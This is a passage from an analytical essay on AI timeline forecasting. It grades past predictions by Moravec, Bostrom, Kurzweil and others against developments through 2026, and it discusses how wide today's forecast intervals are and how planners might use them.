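His date slipped from 1988 to 2038, but he had also made the target much harder. His estimate of the computing power required rose from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, while the price he assumed fell from a few billion dollars to $1,000. Together these changes raised the computing power needed per dollar by more than eight orders of magnitude. His 1974 chart showed transistor costs falling a hundredfold every decade, and at that rate the harder target takes a little over forty years longer to reach. Adding that to 1988 gives about 2030, the year he named in 2004 for the $1,000 machine. His hardware trend had barely changed in thirty years, but he had changed his mind about how much computing the job needed and who would pay for it.

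Extrapolating the trend gave him fairly accurate forecasts. In his 1988 book, he predicted that a $10,000 computer would perform 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second by about 2020 or 2030, and Nvidia's P100 chip reached that speed for less money in 2016. The price target he set in 1998 was also met in the decade he predicted.

Bostrom's hardware dates were right for both of his estimates of the brain's computing power, but his date for software was wrong. He made what he called a wild guess that by about 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about how the brain learns for programmers to copy it. He gave superhuman AI by 2033 less than an even chance, so neither outcome would prove him wrong.

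Kurzweil's best-known date is 2029. Armstrong and Sotala quote him as predicting that a computer would pass the Turing test by then, so that judges could not tell it from a person in conversation. In a message published in *clarification from ray kurzweil* (Marcus, 2024), Kurzweil kept the year and applied it to AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can, though he added that matching the best human poets might take longer. The forecast is therefore about human-level AI. The doubling time he assumed for hardware in 2000, ten or eleven months, was much too short.

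| Forecast | Hardware | Human-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959–1970 | – | 1972–1989: wrong | 1978, by 2000, 1984–2004: all wrong |
| Vinge, 1993 | Continued steady growth: right | – | Not before 2005: right. By 2030: open |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second for $10,000 by the 2020s: right, and early | 2028: open | – |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10<sup>14</sup> for $1,000 in the 2020s: right | 2038: open | – |
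| Bostrom, 1998 | 10<sup>14</sup> by 2004–2008 and 10<sup>17</sup> by 2015–2024: right | Knowledge for the software by 2012: wrong | By 2033, at under 50%: open |
| Kurzweil, 2000 and later | Doubling every 10–11 months: wrong | 2029: open | – |

Apart from Kurzweil's growth rate, the hardware predictions did well. Every date for AI itself that has come due was too early.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

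Whether any of the still-open forecasts has already come true depends on what counts as fulfilling it. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress that managers can schedule because it comes from steady work from progress that depends on insight. Their examples of problems needing insight were the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the prime numbers, and the P = NP question about the limits of computation. They thought the Riemann hypothesis would probably not be proved soon. Researchers proved it with AI in November 2026. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month that Anthropic and OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. AI also handles week-long software tasks.

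AI still falls short in other areas, as METR found when it asked models for new evaluations. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis let language models control a simulated humanoid robot, and the best one succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forum essay that checks forecasts for the year, describes how two AI models judged a forecast that AI could make a good game from a one-paragraph prompt. Both thought a weak version of the forecast had probably come true, but agreed that AI had not met the strong version, which required either a text adventure with ten hours of play as good as an admired existing one or a visual novel clearly better than another.

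| Test | Who used it | Met by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster strength at chess | Good, in 1976, as a sign that ultraintelligence was very close | Yes, decades ago |
| Most intellectual work, about as well as people | The usual sense of human-level AI | Arguable |
| Any cognitive task an educated person can perform | Kurzweil | No |
| Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | A 2025 survey of forecasters | No |
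| Clearly better than the best people in practically every field | Bostrom, for superhuman AI | No |

Whether AI has passed the second test is arguable, because it can complete week-long software tasks and prove new theorems, which most workers can't, but it can't yet do jobs that depend on judgement over months. Someone who thinks it has passed can date human-level AI to 2026. By that date, Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 was three years too late, and Moravec's forecasts of 2028 (made in 1988) and 2038 (made in 1998) were two and twelve years too late. If someone insists on the third test and AI passes it only in 2036, Kurzweil's forecast will have been seven years too early, Moravec's first forecast eight years too early, and his second two years too late.

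Kurzweil could also be right under one wording of his forecast and wrong under another. He has bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine will pass a demanding Turing test by 2029. In September 2025, forecasters answering Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor* (2020) gave this an 85% chance. But a machine could pass as human in conversation and still be unable to do some of the work of an educated person.

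### One-year tests

Most of the long-range dates are still in the future, but forecasters have also made predictions about single years. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over coding during 2027 and then quickly becomes superintelligent. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's first year with what happened. For each measurable prediction, the group calculated how fast events had moved relative to the scenario, and it estimated the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's.

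Individual results varied widely. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at 66% of the pace on the group's published graph, but that graph contained an error. Growth was 104% of the pace the group's model had actually produced. The group judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on pace, but it had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals and later estimated the lead at two months or less.

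The 65% depends partly on how the group combined these results. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The group preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 were about computing, and it considered those less informative than measures of ability.

If progress continued at 65% of the expected pace, an event forecast for three years ahead would come about a year and a half late, and one forecast for twenty years ahead would come almost eleven years late. A one-year test can therefore reveal an error in the assumed rate while the delay is still small, but a forecast that looks close after one year can still be far off over twenty.

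The newsletter AI Digest ran a broader test that asked 421 people at the start of 2025 to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year, and Epoch AI analysed the answers. Half of these forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than workers by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040.

| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
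| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

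The forecasters correctly expected large jumps on all five tests of ability. They did worse on effects outside the laboratory. Revenue was nearly double their forecast, partly because the survey's starting figure was months out of date. Many also gave 80% intervals, and about three-quarters of these contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. For revenue, only 58% did. These results show that people can give reasonable ranges for familiar measures a year ahead. But the seven questions cover the same year and industry, so they amount to far fewer than seven independent trials.

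They are even less help in choosing between dates for human-level AI. The people who expected it by 2030 scored about as well on the five tests of ability as those who expected it later. Two forecasters can agree on next year's scores but date human-level AI decades apart because they disagree about how much the scores matter. Chess is an old example of the same problem. MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* describes a poll of 43 participants at the 1989 computer chess championship, who guessed when a program would beat the world champion. One named the right year, 1997. Twenty-eight guessed later and one said never, while people who extended the trend, including Kurzweil, came very close. But Good was wrong to expect that a program of grandmaster strength would bring ultraintelligence "within an ace".

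Hit rates also depend on which questions people choose. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, counts 31 hits among the 59 one-year predictions it made from 2018 to 2024. Many of the predictions were about unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. A forecaster who knew nothing useful about AI could have scored higher by predicting each year that nothing unusual would happen.

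### Skill or luck

If superhuman AI arrives before 2030, Vinge and Kurzweil will look prescient, but they will deserve less credit than it seems because so many people have published dates. The 95 dates that Armstrong and Sotala studied fall on both sides of a median of 2030, so someone will have named nearly the right year whenever human-level AI appears. If it appears around 2030, the people who said "twenty years" in 2010 will be right, but only by following the same habit that led forecasters astray in 1960.

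People also misremember the failed forecasts. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, and critics still cite this as the classic example of hype. Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser found other clear errors in the article, which got Alan Turing's first name wrong.

Many of the forecasts are also not independent of one another. Muehlhauser traced about 70% of the 65 forecasts in the cleaned collection to three sources: the first AI scientists, a close group of 1990s futurists, and one series of interviews. The collection has only three individual forecasts from 1971 to 1992. All three were made by extrapolating computing power to the level of the brain, and two were Moravec's.

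Some forecasters may also prove right for the wrong reasons. Bostrom expected progress to come from copying the brain's learning rules. He thought backpropagation, which adjusts a network by tracing its errors backwards through the connections, worked badly beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers now use it to train networks with many billions of parameters. Moravec expected robots to acquire the spatial sense of a lizard first, then the adaptability of a mouse, the imagination of a monkey and finally human reasoning, but AI learned to prove theorems before it could reliably tidy a room. If human-level AI arrives by 2038, his forecast of the date will have been correct even though he was wrong about the order in which machines would gain these abilities.

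By a rough calculation, the arrival of superhuman AI by 2030 would be only modest evidence that Vinge had forecasting skill. Somebody in 1993 who knew nothing about the date, and thought arrival equally likely in each of the next hundred years, would have given a 25-year range like his a one-in-four chance of being right. A skilled forecaster's 80% interval is right four times in five, so a success is only about three times as likely if Vinge had skill as if he had none. Three independent successes would be about thirty times as likely, which would be strong evidence. But Vinge and Bostrom both drew on Moravec's work, so success for all three would be only slightly stronger evidence than success for one.

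## How wide today's forecasts are and what would justify them

Unlike Vinge, many forecasters now attach probabilities to their dates, so readers can compare their intervals with a span of ten to twenty years. But most of them forecast human-level AI or the automation of AI research rather than superhuman AI.

### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events, expected most of its members to agree that artificial general intelligence exists. To count, a system must be on sale and cost at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. It must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median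 expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

Assuming the event happens before 2100, the middle half of the experts' probability covers 26 years, so their 80% interval must be wider than that. But the experts leave a 20% chance that the event comes after 2100 or never. Multiplying the probabilities that assume a date before 2100 by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with even odds by about 2057. The 80% interval then has no end date this century.

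AI researchers gave similar dates in a 2023 survey, with a median of 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND. An earlier survey by Grace suggests that such answers spread widely. In *Assessing the future plausibility of future catastrophically dangerous AI*, Turchin calculated that the probability researchers gave for the arrival of such machines rose by about 1.25 percentage points a year between five and twenty-five years ahead. At that rate, a twenty-year interval would cover only 25% of the probability, well short of 80%.

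The AI Futures Project expects much earlier dates. On 10 November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. A company with such AI would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. The second event is the closest to superhuman AI of all the events in these forecasts.

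In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that dates should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He said that if nobody slowed development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Brendan Halstead's forecast in the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) can be used to estimate roughly how wide his interval is. In August he gave a 60% chance that an "automated coder" would exist by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. An automated coder is AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using it. The chance that none exists yet halves over those five years, from 40% to 20%. If it halves again over the next five, to 10%, the late end of his interval is January 2040. The interval can't start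 before he made the forecast, so it is at most about thirteen years wide.

| Forecast | Event | Probabilities | Width of the 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work | If before 2100: 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 | More than 26 years |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 50% by 2047 | Probably far more than 20 years |
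| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | At most about 13 years |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | More likely than not in 2027 | – |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | – |

Of these intervals, only the one for the automation of coding is clearly narrower than twenty years, and it assumes that development goes as fast as technically feasible. The November forecasts similarly assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so any chance of a long pause would lower these probabilities.

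### Disagreement and revision

A narrow interval shows only that its forecaster is confident. Suppose one forecaster's 80% interval is 2027 to 2037 and another's is 2045 to 2055. Someone who trusts them equally should average their probabilities, and the 80% interval of that average runs from about 2029 to 2053, more than twice as wide as either forecaster's own.

Forecasters can disagree even when they share a model. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, expected automated coders later than his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo did. He thought the largest reason was a difference in intuition. When they extrapolated the progress of coding agents, Kokotajlo felt that automated coders would arrive in 2027 or 2028, and Lifland felt they would take longer. They also disagreed about how quickly AI gains "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments. Using Lifland's figure in Kokotajlo's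 version of the model increased the time between automated coding and superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

Forecasters also change their dates. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Three months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November he and his colleagues all thought 2027 likely. A commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave early 2031 as a median for automating all AI research, then reconsidered and admitted that these views were not very stable.

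Revisions are reasonable when evidence arrives, and a forecaster with a wide interval should expect large ones. But a reader should not be able to predict their direction. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that all five expert groups it reviewed had shortened their estimates in recent years. If we had good reason to expect the next revision to be earlier too, today's medians would already be too late. In 2025, however, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to later dates, which is a reason not to assume that the next revision will be earlier.

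The surveyed researchers' median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. If a year of news can move the median that far, the interval around it should be wide. By contrast, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts twice, nine months apart, how much AI would affect society by 2040, their average answer rose by only 0.2 levels on a ten-level scale.

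### How wording moves the answer

Part of the spread comes from how surveys frame their questions. Sarma and colleagues report that a change in framing can shift the median by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same. For example, a survey can ask for the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening, or for the chance that it happens by a given year. People with a settled probability for every year would give matching answers to both. A shift this large suggests that many respondents work out their probabilities only when asked.

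Changing the event being forecast has a much larger effect. The researchers who gave 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task gave 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year difference to the time businesses would need to adopt the machines. The wording of the questions may also explain some of it, since jobs consist of tasks, and machines better than people at every task should be able to do every job. The forecast for full automation had been 2164 only a year earlier.

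Examples in a question can influence the answers too. Early rounds of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave respondents descriptions of slower and faster AI progress. In a discussion of titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a commenter objected that the baseline description was more optimistic about AI than Metaculus or a previous expert survey. Panel members might have given later dates without that baseline. Nobody has measured this effect, and the objection does not apply directly to the 2026 question, which asked for a year.

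### What a review of hardware-based models found

Sarma and colleagues concluded that some inputs to hardware-based forecasts have predictive value. Trends in computing follow from the economics of hardware, investors have money at stake, and measured performance has improved fairly regularly as developers use more computing. These inputs help predict the next few years, but they are much less useful for estimating how much computing superhuman AI would require.

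The review also identified serious gaps. Too few long-range forecasts have reached their target dates to show whether forecasters are calibrated. Leading tests of AI ability often stop being informative within two years, because models reach the top scores or have seen the questions in training. Independent researchers have not systematically checked the most influential forecasting models, and some forecasting organisations are not independent of the industry they forecast. People with similar training in the same organisation still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

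Sarma and colleagues gave more weight to the shift towards earlier dates because surveys, prediction markets and computing models all showed it. Metaculus forecasts fell from about fifty years away to about five years from 2025, even for versions of general AI that include robotics. But these methods are not fully independent, because survey respondents and market traders read the models and see the same news. Language models drafted most of the review, which people then checked and revised, and the team acknowledged that the language models might share blind spots.

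### From human-level to superhuman AI

Most of these forecasts leave out the step from human-level to superhuman AI. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes for that step, which are using more computing power, inventing new methods, combining many AI systems into large groups, and having AI improve itself. These could run in parallel. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI that is more capable than a large organisation of people, which is a higher standard than outperforming the best individuals.

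One estimate is that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. This is the product of 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for better algorithms, rounded down from 11.25. Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. For every copy of an AI system that developers can run today, they could then run more copies than there are people on Earth. That could be enough for a group of human-level systems to outperform an organisation, though any one of them might still not outperform the best physicist.

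Genewein and colleagues think ability might grow in proportion to effective compute, or by only a constant amount each time effective compute grows tenfold. They also think current methods might reach their limits by the end of this decade. If the step to superhuman AI needs four more orders of magnitude of effective compute, it would take four years at their growth rate, or about 23 years if investment stops growing, algorithms stop improving and only hardware price-performance continues to rise. AI that speeds up its own development could shorten the step to a year or two, as in the AI Futures Project's calculations.

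Suppose the 80% interval for the arrival of human-level AI is 15 years wide, and the interval for the time from there to superhuman AI is 10 years wide. If the two errors follow bell curves and are unrelated, the interval for the arrival of superhuman AI is about 18 years wide. If both errors come from the same source, such as a wrong growth rate for computing, it is 25 years wide.

### What would justify an interval

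The most direct test of 80% intervals is calibration, meaning that they contain the outcome about four times in five. Superhuman AI can first arrive only once, so forecasters have to demonstrate calibration on other questions. The AI Digest survey showed that they do fairly well a year ahead, but their recent errors have mostly been underestimates of progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of events and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most and AI experts less, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

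One of the Forecasting Research Institute's questions may soon provide another example. In spring 2026, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. In May, METR measured a time horizon of just over three hours at that reliability. If that horizon has since doubled every 3.6 months, like the horizon at 50% reliability, it passed eight hours around October.

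Good results on traditional forecasting questions may not carry over to dating superhuman AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, but that nobody yet knows how their skill declines on other kinds. The arrival of superhuman AI is an extreme example of those other kinds, because it has no precedent and may be decades away.

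Calibration is also a reason to doubt some models. Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. They then kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. That date therefore comes from simulations of outcomes they had considered very unlikely. Requiring the simulations to match a smaller speed-up in May as well made the forecast later.

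Stating assumptions is a weaker standard, but it lets readers find out why two forecasts differ. The AI Futures Project publishes its parameters, and since August it has said explicitly that its dates assume no deliberate slowdown. The group admitted that its earlier documents implied it had allowed for slowdowns, when some members had assumed there would be none. Readers who know a forecast's assumptions can understand what its interval means, but they still don't know how likely those assumptions are.

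A forecast should also be stable under reasonable changes to its inputs. A METR research note points out that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and that changing only one, which describes whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, can move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Nobody can measure this parameter well, and it alone can move the date by more than the two decades in question.

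The group has tried to correct this. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* it added a method based on coding "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simplest version assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months to automated coding = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>((required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The wait is then 5 × log<sub>2</sub>(19), or about 21 months from August 2026, which gives May 2028. The full model requires an uplift of 32 instead of 20, which adds less than four months.

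The present uplift matters more. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4, while Kokotajlo took 1.04 as a lower bound from a METR study. The wait is 13 months with the first figure and 44 months with the second. This range of about two and a half years makes the formula much more stable than the time-horizon method, but only for automated coding. Kokotajlo became more confident because the methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave him nearly the same date. But he had guessed the parameters for all three, and the group acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their views.

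An interval can also be good enough for a particular decision. An official deciding whether to start a five-year safety programme mainly needs the chance that superhuman AI arrives before the programme ends. Moving the late end of the interval from 2060 to 2090 would not change the decision, so the interval can be useful to the official without dating the arrival to within twenty years. A pension fund might need the later dates as well. Stability is the most relevant of these standards that anyone can now apply to the claim that arrival can be dated to within twenty years, because calibration on long-range forecasts will take decades to establish.

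### Planning without a precise date

Vinge (2005) advised planners to work out several credible scenarios instead of relying on a single grand projection. The founders of the consultancy GBN had done this for oil prices. Planners would then watch for signs of which scenario was happening, so that they could take advantage of opportunities or perhaps prevent a bad future. Vinge admitted that scenarios would not cover every surprise, but he hoped they would leave people more flexible than a single projection would.

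Sarma and colleagues make nearly the same recommendation. They say planners who expect AI to take a long time should reconsider if AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. The first sign may be close, since the best models can already finish week-long tasks about half the time. Mowshowitz similarly concluded that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when superintelligence takes longer.

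The best reply to Vinge is that scenarios do not show how much to spend preparing for each. A government with a limited budget would prepare differently if early arrival had a 2% chance than if it had a 40% chance. So it needs probabilities, and extrapolation is one way to get them. Vinge himself built three of his four scenarios on possible futures of Moore's law.

*Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raises a different objection to trend lines. It accepts that a line that has been straight for years will often stay straight for another year or two, but argues that nobody knows what height on the line corresponds to the ability that matters. Developers can project a model's "perplexity", a measure of how well it predicts text, but they have to build the model to find out whether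 that perplexity makes it good at chess. This resembles Yudkowsky's argument that nobody knows the computing requirement.

The uplift formula is the best reply to this objection. The definition of an automated coder roughly determines the formula's threshold, and a large disagreement about that threshold changes the date by only a few months. The objection still holds for superhuman AI, because nobody knows what value on any existing measure would show that a machine outperforms the best people in practically every field.

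Turchin proposed that safety planners should prepare for the earliest plausible date of dangerous AI instead of the median, and suggested using the date by which its probability reaches 5%. A bridge engineer needs to know when the bridge might first collapse, not when the chance of collapse reaches 50%. Planners who prepare for the median date of dangerous AI will be too late in half of all cases. Turchin's "dangerous AI" also includes narrower systems that could help cause a global catastrophe, so it could arrive before superhuman AI.

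Forecasters may agree more easily on when the chance reaches 5% than on the median. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts implied a 20% chance by 2039, which reaches 5% in about 2029 if it is spread evenly over the years. Lifland and colleagues' figures give at least a 5% chance by 2027 of AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks. The 5% dates are about two years apart, compared with roughly thirty years for the medians.

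But the 5% date depends on the part of the distribution where forecasters have the least evidence. It can also fail to get any closer, because at the rate of 1.25 percentage points a year that Turchin found in Grace's earlier survey, it is always four years away unless forecasters change their minds. The date he obtained from that survey has passed without superhuman AI arriving, though that is unsurprising for an event with a 5% chance. Preparing only for early arrival can also do harm. Turchin warned that rushed attempts to ban AI could damage slower work on making it safe. His proposal gives planners a sensible deadline for emergency preparations, but someone deciding whether to begin a twenty-year research programme needs the later dates.

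In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, Bostrom defended the more modest claim that there was a substantial probability of machines outsmarting humans within fifty years. He wrote the original paper in 1999 and published it in 2003, so the period ends around 2050. He wanted people to take the possibility seriously, which does not require a precise date.

Ellen Jenkins objected that Bostrom treated processing speed as intelligence. He replied that he used it only to estimate what hardware a copy of human thinking would need, and that the result would also depend on the software. Jerry Ravetz argued that larger programs contain enough faults to cancel the gains from faster machines. Bostrom thought this applied at most to classical AI, with its hand-written programs, because brains work reliably despite noisy, unreliable parts. The success of trained neural networks has since supported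 his view. He conceded that software looked harder than hardware, but saw no good reason to conclude that the software would take more than fifty years.

His claim is consistent with almost all current forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give some of the later dates, but even their forecasts imply about a 40% chance by 2050. The best objection is that "substantial" could mean 10% or 60%, so the claim could not be proved wrong whether or not the machines arrived. It was enough to justify studying the problem in 2003, but too vague to help a government choose between a five-year and a thirty-year programme.
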